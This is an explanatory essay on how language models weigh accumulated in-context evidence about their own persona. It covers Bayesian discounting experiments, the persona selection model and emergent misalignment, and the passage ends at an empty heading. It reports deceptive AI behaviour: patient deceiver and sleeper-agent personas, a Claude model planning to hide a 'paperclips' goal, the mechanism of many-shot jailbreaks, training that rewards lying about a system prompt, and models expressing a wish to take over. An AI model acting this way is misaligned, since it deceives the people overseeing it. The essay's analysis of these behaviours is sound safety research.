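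Researchers have offered several compatible explanations. Barbero and colleagues attribute the advantage of early text partly to its having more paths to the final state, and the advantage of recent text to a bias learned in training, since nearby words usually help most in predicting the next one. Veseli and colleagues suggest that models may show the U-shaped pattern in short inputs because they trained mainly on short texts. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) attributes the weakness in the middle to long training texts that seldom teach a model that crucial information can appear anywhere. In its experiments, training Mistral 7B on questions whose answers lay in short segments anywhere in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens greatly reduced this weakness, so training can offset much of any bias the architecture creates.

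By mid-2025, where a sentence appeared in the text had stopped mattering in at least one simple test. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), by Hong, Troynikov and Huber, evaluated 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It hid one sentence at 11 different positions in essays or scientific papers and found no notable difference between positions. Accuracy still fell as the text grew, and it fell faster when the question and the hidden sentence were less similar in meaning. Adding a single misleading sentence on the same topic also lowered accuracy. Chroma works on retrieval software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long contexts are unreliable.

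That last finding applies to spotting a hidden lie. If an assistant has written "all the tests passed" fifty times and the claim was false once, the 49 true reports act as the misleading sentences. To pick out the false one, the model must match each report with the tool output before it.

Chroma also tested models on chat histories, using 306 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark about past conversations. Each model answered every question twice, once with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. Written reasoning improved results on both versions but did not close the gap. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not contain the dates it needed, although it did. With the Claude models, much of the gap came from such refusals to answer, so the gap partly reflects caution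 as well as failed reading.

### From finding a fact to pooling many

According to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), current leading models have largely saturated RULER, a widely used test of long-context retrieval, but not OOLONG. In OOLONG, described in *Oolong* (2025), a model reads hundreds or thousands of short texts strung together and answers questions about the whole set. It might have to say which category is the most common, how many examples belong to it, or how the mix changed after a certain date. No single passage contains the answer, and the context can range from 1,000 to 4 million tokens.

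Other tests show the same gap between finding and pooling. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), Qwen3-235B scored 92.3 per cent on questions about a single document at 128,000 tokens, but 75.5 per cent on questions that required counting or comparing across documents. Scores on these aggregation questions also dropped sharply with length:

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
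|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 92.6% | 80.8% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 86.7% | 70.6% | 55.2% |

*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On contexts of 128,000 tokens or more, these three did well on several of the easier versions of its tasks, but every model's performance collapsed as the tasks became harder. Newer models may do better.

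*Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026) tested a method similar to keeping a tally of slips in a summary. The method reduces a long set of records to a small running aggregate and gives the model only that aggregate. Across 174 tasks, this worked better than giving the model the full records, and the advantage remained in the 94 tasks whose records fit in the context.

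None of these benchmarks measures persona evidence, and they could mislead in either direction. Retrieval tests include a question that specifies what to look for. When an assistant writes its next reply, usually nobody has asked whether it lied 700 turns ago, so a perfect retrieval score may overstate how much an old lie affects the reply. Aggregation tests require a correct answer, but a model that can't distinguish 180 honest turns from 200 may still lean heavily towards the honest persona, so a poor score may understate how much of the record it uses.

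### Learning from many examples

A closer comparison is in-context learning, where a prompt gives solved examples before a new problem. Long windows can hold hundreds or thousands of examples, and on some tasks accuracy keeps rising as developers add more. Models can therefore benefit from many separate pieces of text spread over a long context. The internal persona measure moved towards the right character as first-person statements accumulated, which suggests that persona cues can add up too, at least over short texts.

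Part of the gain may again come from retrieval, here of the few examples most similar to the new problem. *TabICLv2* (2026), which presents a model that makes predictions about tables from the labelled rows in its context, describes dilution as an obstacle to focusing sharply on the relevant rows. If similarity explains most of the improvement, a larger set of examples helps mainly because it is more likely to include a good match.

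But a model that only averages can also become more accurate as the record grows. With the earlier pair of personas, which give warm replies 60 and 40 per cent of the time, an observer who knows only the proportion of warm replies is wrong about 27 per cent of the time after ten replies and about 2 per cent after a hundred. The observer improves without knowing how many replies there were, because the average itself becomes more reliable.

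This observer can't judge how confident to be. Six warm replies out of ten favour the good persona by 0.8 nats, or a little over 2 to 1, while six hundred out of a thousand favour it by 81 nats. The proportion is the same in both cases, so a model that mapped it to one fixed level of confidence would be far too sure in the short conversation or far too unsure in the long one. Accuracy on in-context examples doesn't reveal this error, because it depends only on which answer the model prefers.

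The error may do little harm for warmth and other frequent cues, since the average still points to the right persona. But a persona that slips once in a thousand turns differs from a good one by only a tenth of a percentage point in that average, and a clean record shows no difference at all. Good results with thousands of examples are therefore weak evidence that a model would keep lowering the weight it gives that persona over thousands of clean turns.

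## How strongly models discount older observations

To measure how much of the evidence models use, several research groups have shown them a series of simple observations, such as coin flips, and compared the models' predicted probabilities after each one with those given by Bayes' rule.

The expectation that the two should match goes back to *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), this was the first Bayesian explanation of in-context learning. Xie and colleagues argued that pretraining documents stay coherent over long stretches, which teaches a model to infer the hidden concept behind a text. When a prompt contains solved examples, the model infers the concept they share. A persona can be such a concept, so the theory supports the idea that good conduct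 accumulates as evidence. But when Xie and colleagues trained small models on synthetic text, the results also depended on the order of the examples, which an ideal reader would ignore if the examples were independent.

### Coins and dice that change halfway

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed small open models 100 coin flips. The first 50 came from a coin that lands heads 75 per cent of the time, and the last 50 from one that lands heads 25 per cent of the time. After each flip, the researchers recorded the probability the model gave that the next flip would be heads.

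An ideal observer who assumes a single coin keeps two counts, $\alpha$ for heads and $\beta$ for tails, and predicts heads with probability $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Gupta and colleagues added a discount factor $\gamma$, which shrinks both counts at every flip:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \gamma\alpha + I(H), \qquad \beta \leftarrow \gamma\beta + I(T)$$

Here $I(H)$ is 1 if the latest flip was heads and 0 otherwise, and $I(T)$ is the same for tails. With $\gamma = 1$, every flip counts equally. With a smaller $\gamma$, a flip $k$ steps old has weight $\gamma^k$. Over an endless series, these weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which one can read as the length of the model's memory in flips.

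| Model | Best-fitting γ | Memory in flips | Weight of a flip ten steps back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.91 | 11.2 | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 28% |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 | 27% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 2.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | under 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 | under 0.1% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 | under 0.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 0.31 | 1.4 | under 0.1% |

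Gupta and colleagues describe this as Bayesian updating that slightly discounts older observations. That description fits the base Llama 3.1 8B, but the post-trained (instruct) version has a fitted memory of only two flips. They also note that instruct models generally have shorter memories, which is true of Llama and Gemma but not of Mistral, whose instruct version has the longest memory in the table.

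*Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2025) extended the test to a loaded die whose favoured face changes and to random numbers whose average drops from 2 to −2. Both changes came after the 50th of 100 observations. The best-fitting $\gamma$ was below 1 on both tasks for the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B.

### The ceiling on log-odds

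Zhang and colleagues apply the discount to the whole belief. Before each new observation, they raise every hypothesis's probability to the power $\gamma$ and rescale the results so that they sum to one. For two personas, this multiplies the old log-odds by $\gamma$. If $L_t$ is the log-odds in favour of the good persona after turn $t$, and that turn supplies $e_t$ nats, then

$$L_t = \gamma L_{t-1} + e_t$$

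If every turn supplies the same evidence $e$, the log-odds stop rising when the loss at each step, $(1-\gamma)L$, equals the gain:

$$L = \frac{e}{1-\gamma}$$

With Llama 3.1 8B's discount factor and 0.05 nats per good turn, the ceiling is 0.42 nats, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The model reaches most of that in about 20 turns, and the next thousand add almost nothing. A window that holds eight turns would have nearly the same ceiling, although it would drop each turn all at once rather than gradually.

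Discounting also weakens misleading evidence. A false claim that initially provides 5 nats of evidence for the harmful persona would provide 1.4 nats ten turns later and 0.4 nats after twenty, even though the full claim was still in the context.

These figures rest on the large assumption that one turn of conversation is equivalent to one coin flip. A turn contains hundreds of tokens, and the experiments don't show whether forgetting depends on the number of tokens, sentences or turns. There is also some evidence that instructions last much longer than these figures imply. With a discount factor of 0.88 per exchange, Ding and colleagues' reminder to Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have kept only 8 per cent of its weight after 20 exchanges, but its effect had not declined. The score was close to the top of its scale, which could hide some weakening, but probably not that much.

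### What a fading belief falls back to

In Zhang and colleagues' filter, the prior is part of the belief that shrinks. Writing out the sum makes this visible:

$$L_t = \gamma^t L_0 + \sum_{s=1}^{t} \gamma^{t-s} e_s$$

The prior log-odds $L_0$ fade along with the older evidence. Without new evidence, the log-odds therefore approach zero rather than returning to $L_0$, which means the two personas approach equal weight.

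A variant could keep the prior at full weight and discount only the evidence:

$$L_t = L_0 + \sum_{s=1}^{t} \gamma^{t-s} e_s$$

Suppose the post-trained model, given its system prompt, starts with 1 per cent on a harmful persona, and 200 good turns follow. With $\gamma = 0.88$, the harmful persona ends up with these weights:

| Evidence per good turn | Perfect memory | Discounted evidence, fixed prior | Discounted evidence and prior |
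|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 nats | under 10⁻⁶² | 0.003% | 0.3% |
| 0.05 nats | 0.00005% | 0.66% | 40% |
| 0.001 nats | 0.82% | 0.99% | 49.8% |
| 0 nats | 1% | 1% | 50% |

With a fixed prior, discounting older observations loses most of what the model could have learned, but good behaviour never makes the harmful persona more probable. If the prior fades too, the probability of the harmful persona rises from 1 to 40 per cent over 200 turns of good conduct. To keep it at 1 per cent, each good turn would have to supply 0.55 nats of evidence against the harmful persona, far more than an ordinary courteous reply could supply against a patient saboteur.

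The flat end point also depends on how one divides up the personas, because it gives each one equal weight. Harmful personas get half the total weight if there is one good persona and one harmful one, but 95 per cent if there is one good persona and nineteen harmful ones. A model whose beliefs flattened would drift towards arbitrary characters whenever its context contained little evidence about who was speaking. In Ding and colleagues' tests, however, GPT-4o still answered almost exactly like a standard assistant after meaningless filler, which counts against flattening at anything like the fitted rates.

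The two papers' filters make different predictions after an unbroken run of one outcome. After 50 heads in a row, a Bayesian observer who started with no preference would give tails a 1.9 per cent chance. With $\gamma = 0.88$, Zhang and colleagues' filter gives tails about 10 per cent, and Gupta and colleagues' gives 0.02 per cent. The first figure is too high because the filter keeps pulling its estimate back towards a flat distribution. The second is far too low because the filter shrinks the initial count for tails along with everything else, so the prior loses its weight. Neither group fitted its filter to an unbroken run, so their estimates of $\gamma$ can't show which filter a real model resembles.

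### When forgetting is rational

In all three tasks the source changed halfway through, so forgetting older observations improves the prediction. After the 100 flips in Gupta and colleagues' task, an observer who remembers every flip and assumes a single coin expects heads about half the time. The coin in use after the change gives heads a quarter of the time, and an observer who has forgotten the early flips makes an estimate much closer to that.

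A fitted $\gamma$ below 1 therefore doesn't show that a model always discounts older observations. A model could give every flip full weight while the coin looked stable, then drop the old flips once a run of tails revealed a change, and a single $\gamma$ fitted to the whole series would still be below 1. The same model might discount nothing over a thousand good turns, because they would contain no sign of a change.

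Zhang and colleagues also restricted $\gamma$ to at most 1 when fitting, so they could detect forgetting but not too much weight on early evidence. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) uses a formula that allows for either. Its parameter $\beta$ is zero when all evidence counts equally, positive when recent evidence counts more, and negative when early evidence counts more.

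For personas, some forgetting may be correct. Stories switch between speakers and internet threads between authors, so a model trained on such text has reason to expect that the character may change. Suppose that before each turn there is a chance $h$ that a new persona takes over, drawn from the prior. If $q$ is the harmful persona's present weight and $\pi$ its prior weight, its weight before the next turn should be

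$$(1-h)\,q + h\pi$$

Without evidence, repeating this step brings $q$ back to $\pi$, so this rational forgetting leads to the prior, not to a flat distribution. If $\pi$ and $h$ are both 1 per cent and each good turn provides 0.05 nats of evidence against the harmful persona, that persona's weight settles at about 0.16 per cent. This is about a sixth of its starting value, but thousands of times higher than it would be after 200 turns with perfect memory. However strong the evidence, the weight before the next turn can't fall below $h\pi$, which is one in 10,000 here.

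*Forgetting as a Feature* (2026) goes further and proposes imposing exponential forgetting, with a method that samples items from the history, giving older items less weight, before the model reasons about them. This could help if personas change over time, but if the danger is a fixed persona that slips once in a thousand turns, it would discard most of the record needed to detect those slips.

### How many new observations an old record is worth

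Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, removed the main excuse for forgetting. They gave nine open-weight models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, a record of coin flips followed by 16 more that the prompt described as new observations of the same coin. By varying the share of heads in each part, they measured how far the old record ($a$) and the new flips ($S$) moved the model's estimate. With $m$ new flips, the old record is worth

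$$w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

new observations. For a Bayesian observer, a record of 64 flips is worth exactly 64.

The models treated it as worth between 20 and 53, and the largest came no closer to 64 than the smallest. So they did undervalue the older record, but by much less than the earlier experiments suggest. If a model discounts every flip by $\gamma$, then a record of 64 flips followed by 16 new ones is worth

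$$16\,(x + x^2 + x^3 + x^4), \qquad x = \gamma^{16}$$

Even with the highest discount factor that Gupta and colleagues found, 0.91, the record would be worth fewer than five new flips. A record worth 20 or 53 new flips corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.967 or 0.995, or a memory of roughly 30 or 210 observations. At 0.05 nats per good turn, the ceiling would be between 1.5 and 10 nats instead of 0.42. Part of the difference may come from the question, since Li and colleagues asked for an estimate of how many of the next hundred flips would be heads, whereas Gupta and colleagues read the probability of the next outcome.

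Forgetting can't be the whole explanation either. When Li and colleagues replaced the 64 flips with a statement of the counts, that summary counted as anywhere from 9 to 151 flips, and no discount factor of 1 or less can make 64 flips count as 151. In the models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, a summary counted as a few dozen flips whether it reported 8 or 64. A compacted history could therefore carry too much or too little weight, depending on the model.

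The record of outcomes and the stated rate also affected different kinds of answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, moving the share of heads in the record from 0 to 1 would raise the probability of heads as the next outcome by 0.74, but the same change in a stated rate would raise it by only 0.01. When asked for an estimate, the smaller models relied far more on stated figures than on the record. Larger models followed the record in their estimates too. If the smaller models treated personas the same way, a sentence such as "the assistant has been honest throughout" could change what the model says about its own character while hardly affecting how it behaves.

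Li and colleagues conclude that the models store an answer without the evidence behind it and recompute its strength by rereading the text. In two 8-billion-parameter models, the researchers wrote a record's answer directly into the internal states. The answer remained after a neutral passage, but 16 new flips undid it. A conclusion about the persona that remains after the turns behind it are deleted might be just as easy to overturn. Having the model write out the counts first helped a great deal, making 64 observations worth 58 to 67 in either form. The answer followed the written count even when the count was wrong.

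### Over-reaction and under-reaction

Results from other 2026 experiments differ on which way models err. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters 100 coin flips, one per turn, with the probability of heads fixed at 25, 50 or 75 per cent. The smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 50 per cent, while the larger models' predictions often moved too far towards 0 or 100 per cent.

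A belief that fades towards flat would keep predictions too close to 50 per cent, but it would not make them overshoot on average. An observer who remembers only the last few flips of a coin that lands heads 75 per cent of the time makes erratic predictions, but they average at most about 75 per cent. The prompt may explain part of the overshoot, because it asked the model to predict the next flip, and the best single guess for a coin that favours heads is always heads. A model could be confident in that guess without believing that the coin nearly always lands heads.

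A harder task in the same benchmark is closer to inferring a character. The model saw 50 film ratings from an unknown user, had to infer which of four types the user was, and then predicted the user's rating of another film. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but not reliably better at predicting the rating. A model might similarly represent the right persona but not act on it as much as it should.

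Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for beliefs about an opponent's type in the internal states of models playing a repeated game against an opponent with a fixed strategy. In Llama 3.1 70B, this belief at first changed by about as much as Bayes' rule requires. Later it changed too little, and by round 10 the correlation between actual and correct updates had fallen below half its starting value.

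The researchers interpret this as under-reaction to new information, but a discounted filter would produce much the same pattern. Near its ceiling, a discounting model loses about as much evidence at each step as it gains, so its belief hardly moves even if it gives the newest observation full weight. A surprising move by the opponent would separate the two explanations. An under-reacting model would shift too little, whereas a discounting model at its ceiling would shift about twice as far as Bayes' rule requires, because the loss of old evidence and the contrary new evidence would push its belief in the same direction. Neither explanation fits well with the finding that, in round 15, the opponent's first move was among the easiest to recover from the model's internal states. This resembles the position effects in long documents more than a steady fading.

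Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, found that five frontier models, including GPT-5.4, over-reacted to new evidence when choosing successive batches of experiments to find better proteins, catalysts and other materials. Another model read their written reasoning and estimated what they believed at each step. The test relied on the martingale property, which says that a rational agent can't predict the direction of its own next change of mind. These models' beliefs moved predictably away from their earlier beliefs. The researchers also corrected an error in earlier versions of the test that made even a rational agent seem to over-react when measurements were noisy.

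The models over-reacted at every step, but by far the largest shift came with the first batch of data, which replaced most of the prior belief. Later updates were closer to correct. A constant discount factor doesn't predict this sharp difference. If beliefs about personas behaved this way, the opening turns of a conversation would quickly outweigh whatever post-training had made probable.

Whether models write out their reasoning explains some of the disagreement. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) reports that models generally violate Bayes' rule, but this holds mainly with reasoning switched off. In one task, the prompt described eight invented classes of protein, their starting probabilities and how likely each test result was for each class. Without reasoning, the models' final probability for the right class was over 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian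 agent's. With reasoning, recent models matched the correct probabilities almost exactly. In a guessing game, Gemma 4 31B with reasoning stayed mostly consistent over as many as ten answers.

This shows that recent models can apply Bayes' rule to a short list of observations when someone asks them to and supplies the probabilities. An assistant in an ordinary conversation usually gets neither the request nor the probabilities, so its next reply depends on the kind of updating measured in the tests without reasoning.

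### Whether attention causes the discounting

Gupta and colleagues found almost no correlation between the attention a group of flips received and the quality of the estimate (0.02 for flips from one coin and −0.03 for flips from the other). This is evidence against attention dilution as the cause of the forgetting, because if it were the cause, models should update better when they attend more to old evidence.

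Zhang and colleagues report that on the die task, Llama 3.1 8B deviated less from its best-fitting filter when it attended more to past observations (a correlation of −0.85). They describe attention as a primary modulator of how well the model updates, but in their introduction they state the opposite, that the quality of inference is "decoupled from the raw magnitude of attention scores".

Gupta and colleagues compared estimates with the result of perfect memory, while Zhang and colleagues compared them with a filter that already forgets, so the two groups measured different things. The correlation of −0.85 also comes from successive steps of a series. As the record grows, past observations may receive more of the attention while predictions become steadier, and the two would then correlate even if neither caused the other. Neither group tested whether changing the attention changes forgetting.

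### Evidence about characters

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tested personas rather than coins in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They used five sets of 1,000 statements, covering psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The model had to accept or reject each statement as something it would say. The prompt contained up to 128 examples in which an assistant had answered as the persona would, and they measured the probability that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct would answer the next question the same way.

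They also used activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to the model's internal states to push it towards a persona or away from it. If $c$ is the persona and $c'$ its absence, their equation for the log-odds is

$$\log\frac{P(c \mid x)}{P(c' \mid x)} = b + a\,m + k N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $b$ is the post-trained model's prior log-odds, $m$ is the strength of the steering, $N$ is the number of examples, and $a$, $k$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. The paper writes $k$ as $\gamma$, but it isn't a discount factor. With $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the evidence grows without limit, but more slowly than the number of examples.

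For steering strengths left out of the fit, predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98 on average over the five personas. Two other small models gave 0.98 and 0.97, and Llama 3.1 70B, which took on a persona after only a few examples, gave 0.98. The equation also predicts the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not:

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{a m + b}{k}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

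These predictions correlated with the observed turning points at 0.97.

The prior $b$ keeps its full weight in this equation, however many examples follow. The good fit therefore suggests that the prior is fixed rather than fading, though Bigelow and colleagues did not test a fading prior. The results also fit poorly with the discount factor of 0.47 that Gupta and colleagues found for the same model. With that factor, the evidence would reach 98 per cent of its maximum after five examples, but the smaller models often needed more than a few examples to adopt a persona.

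How much evidence a long record provides depends heavily on which rule holds. The next table shows the evidence for the good persona if the first good turn supplies 0.05 nats. The middle column uses $\alpha = 1/2$ for illustration.

| Good turns | Perfect memory | Growth with the square root | Discount factor of 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 nats | 0.16 nats | 0.30 nats |
| 100 | 5 nats | 0.5 nats | 0.42 nats |
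| 1,000 | 50 nats | 1.6 nats | 0.42 nats |
| 10,000 | 500 nats | 5 nats | 0.42 nats |

The experiment can't show which column describes a long conversation. Once the persona's answer has a probability near 100 per cent, further evidence barely changes it, so a rule with a high ceiling could fit the same curves. Every example in a prompt also favoured the same persona, so the fit can't show whether old examples lose weight or each new one adds less. These have opposite effects when behaviour changes. A single lie after hundreds of honest turns could outweigh them if old examples lose weight, but would hardly matter if each new example adds less.

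## Which personas the prior favours after post-training

Bigelow and colleagues fitted an equation in which the log-odds of a persona equal a constant plus a contribution from the examples in the context. Deleting the examples leaves only the constant. The danger of losing a record of good conduct therefore depends on how much weight harmful personas had before the conversation began.

### Three different priors

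A pretrained model continuing a dialogue between a human and an "Assistant" may make the Assistant manipulative or helpful, because its training text contains both kinds of character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions an early workaround by Askell and colleagues (2021), who placed fourteen conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's question, which made a helpful continuation the most probable one.

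Post-training builds that preference into the parameters, so the model no longer needs the example conversations. The post-trained model's prior is the weight it gives each persona with an empty context. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) uses the empty context as its baseline too, and defines a shift in a model's beliefs as the change

$$p(y \mid x, \varnothing) \to p(y \mid x, c)$$

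where $x$ is a question, $y$ the answer, $\varnothing$ the empty context and $c$ the accumulated one. Even this baseline contains some evidence, because the question is text as well.

The system prompt then shifts the weights again. For a harmful persona against a good one, the log-odds are

$$L = L_{\text{pre}} + \Delta_{\text{post}} + e_{\text{prompt}} + \sum_t e_t$$

Here $L_{\text{pre}}$ is the pretrained model's prior log-odds, $\Delta_{\text{post}}$ is the change from post-training, $e_{\text{prompt}}$ is the evidence in the system prompt, and the sum covers the turns the model can still read. Truncation removes terms from the sum. If it removes all of them but keeps the system prompt, the model returns to its post-trained prior given that prompt. If it also removes the system prompt, as can happen in llama.cpp, the model returns to its post-trained prior without a prompt. It can't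 return to the pretrained prior, because truncation doesn't change the parameters.

Suppose the pretrained model gives a harmful persona a weight of 10 per cent, and post-training supplies 7 nats of evidence against it. The weight falls to about one in 10,000, and a model that loses a whole conversation from its context returns to that weight. If post-training supplies no evidence against the persona, the weight stays at 10 per cent. Nardo's reasons for expecting harmful opposites came mostly from novels and internet forums, so they apply to $L_{\text{pre}}$. Whether they matter for a deployed assistant depends on $\Delta_{\text{post}}$.

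### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah work at Anthropic, and their account treats post-training as Bayesian updating. Pretraining gives the model a distribution over possible Assistants, some helpful, some rude, some manipulative. Each training episode consists of an input $x_i$ and a reply $y_i$. Training on it raises the weight of the characters who would have replied that way and lowers the weight of the others. For two personas, this amounts to

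$$\frac{P(H \mid \text{training})}{P(G \mid \text{training})} = \frac{P(H)}{P(G)} \times \prod_i \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, H)}{P(y_i \mid x_i, G)}$$

This update has the same form as the one over a conversation, except that the parameters store the result. Marks and colleagues stress that the result is still a distribution over personas, which the context can shift further. They explain many-shot jailbreaks this way, since a long prompt full of examples in which an assistant obeys harmful requests provides overwhelming evidence that this Assistant obeys every request.

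Some of the evidence comes from surprising effects of narrow training. A model trained to use archaic names for birds can answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for example by saying that the United States has 38 states. The training examples never mentioned the number of states, but a writer who used those bird names would probably have given the old number.

Assistants also describe themselves in ways that make sense only for characters from the training text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained a craving for sugar by referring to "our ancestors". Another Claude model, running a vending machine, promised to deliver a customer's order in person, wearing a blazer and tie. It is hard to see why post-training would have rewarded these self-descriptions.

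Researchers have found features in the models' internal states, recurring patterns that correspond to particular concepts. One feature in Claude Opus 4.5 is active in stories about characters who hide their thoughts, and also when the assistant fails to reveal something it knows. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the internal states that tracks how much a character resembles an AI assistant. This direction also exists in the pretrained versions of the models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. Post-training therefore appears to select from characters the model already had. Marks and colleagues warn that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret, which would make this evidence look stronger than it is.

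In one of their examples, they started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with an unfinished sentence about being careful not to reveal a secret goal. The model completed it with "making paperclips", the standard goal of a runaway AI in thought experiments, and went on to plan how to keep that goal hidden. Anthropic's training is unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, so the goal most likely came from pretraining text about AI. But the sentence had already established that the assistant had a secret goal, so the completion shows which goal the model treats as probable for a deceptive assistant, but not how probable a deceptive assistant was before that sentence was added.

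### Doubts about how complete the account is

Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its persona explains. At one extreme, the model has no aims of its own and runs the Assistant as an operating system runs a program. At the other, the model has alien goals and plays the Assistant only while that is useful. An intermediate possibility is that the model has a simple mechanism for switching personas. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged might learn to change character whenever the user seems bored. The system would then pursue engagement even though none of its characters wanted that.

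The model might also simulate a whole story in which the Assistant is sincere at first and later corrupted, or is a sleeper agent without knowing it. The Assistant's good conduct would then be honest but would provide no evidence against such a story.

Post-training seems to change more than the Assistant's character. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant a task the assistant likes, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over many variants of the test, the pretrained version mostly stayed near 50 per cent. If the model had only learned which Assistant it was voicing, we wouldn't expect it to make a user's coin land in the Assistant's favour. One explanation they offer is that the Assistant's traits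 leak into other characters. If so, post-training may also make other personas milder, but the coin test doesn't measure that.

They are also unsure how accurate the account will remain as training grows. Much more post-training would give a model more opportunity to learn goals that belong to no persona, which weakens one reason for trusting the account. But post-training grew substantially during 2025, and they had not noticed the account predicting behaviour any worse. They find it plausible that it will stay as useful as it has been.

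### What training can and cannot remove

The product over training episodes has one factor for every reply. If a persona would have given exactly the same replies as the good one, each factor is 1, so its odds against the good persona stay the same however long training lasts. Nardo made this argument about RLHF in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*. A deceptive character who suspects that the raters are watching gives the answers they want, so the ratings favour it along with the sincere one.

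In the comments, cfoster0 asked how RLHF would causally strengthen such a character. A persona that behaves well and later starts ranting about toaster ovens would also have earned good ratings, yet nobody worries about it. Ratings apply only to text the model produced in training. If a hidden persona never made that text differ from what the good persona would have written, it received no reward that the good persona didn't also receive.

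On the Bayesian account each side is right about something. Suppose that the pretrained model's prior has these weights, and that training eliminates all open misbehaviour:

| Persona | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 91% |
| Openly bad | 45% | 0% |
| Patient deceiver | 5% | 9% |

The deceiver's share nearly doubles because training shifts the openly bad persona's weight to the remaining personas. The good persona is still ten times as probable as the deceiver, as it was before training. Training of this kind makes the model much safer overall, but most of the remaining risk comes from characters that the training can't detect.

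Nardo later described a population of a thousand characters in which training kills the badly behaved ones and the rest learn to hide. Another commenter replied that a model contains no such population. It has a single set of parameters, which training changes in small steps, so "surviving" is only a metaphor. A third suggested a possible mechanism, in which a circuit might produce good behaviour whenever some internal quantity is positive, as it always was in training, and the opposite behaviour if the quantity ever became negative. Strengthening the circuit would then strengthen both behaviours. In partial support, this commenter reported that a small agent they had trained to balance a pole became incompetent when an extra input moved far from its training value. A reply pointed out that the agent had only become incompetent, whereas a harmful persona would have to pursue the wrong aim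 competently.

Post-training can also directly favour a dishonest persona. Marks and colleagues discuss training an assistant to keep its system prompt confidential. If training rewards the reply "I do not have a system prompt", it rewards a lie, which a dishonest persona is more likely to tell. If a dishonest persona were twice as likely as an honest one to give that reply, each such episode would add 0.69 nats in favour of dishonesty. Rewarding a reply that openly declines to disclose the prompt avoids this. Marks and colleagues expect a similar problem from training an otherwise warm assistant to deny that it has emotions, since a person who talked that way would seem to be hiding something.

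### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence that a model can still adopt a harmful persona after post-training comes from Betley and colleagues (2025). They trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and it then expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broadly harmful behaviour "emergent misalignment".

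The persona account explains this broad misalignment by the kind of person who would slip security holes into someone's code. That person could be malicious, a saboteur or generally sarcastic, and would give unpleasant answers to other questions too. Models do not become broadly misaligned when the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, which the account also predicts. A helpful assistant would write the code in that case too, so it is hardly evidence of malice.

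Wang and colleagues (2025) found a "toxic persona" feature in versions of GPT-4o that had become misaligned in this way. They could increase or reduce the misaligned behaviour by changing how active the feature was. In pretraining documents, the same feature activates on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the narrow training seems to have made an existing sort of character more active.

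However, these results are a very weak measure of prior weight. If insecure code is ten times as probable from a malicious persona as from a good one, each independent training example supplies 2.3 nats of evidence for the malicious persona. A thousand examples then multiply the odds by $10^{1000}$, so the result would be the same whether the post-trained model had started with 1 per cent on malicious personas or one part in a trillion.

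Emergent misalignment is more informative about the relative probability of different explanations. A character who writes insecure code but is otherwise pleasant would be just as likely to produce the training examples as a malicious one. On the Bayesian account, training doesn't change the relative weights of two characters that predict the same text. So if the trained model is broadly hostile, the hostile character must already have had a fair amount of weight compared with the careless one. The good assistant could still have been far more probable than either before training.

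Narrow training changes a model's parameters, so a model misaligned by this training returns to a misaligned prior when the conversation drops out of its context.

### Shifting the persona with text alone

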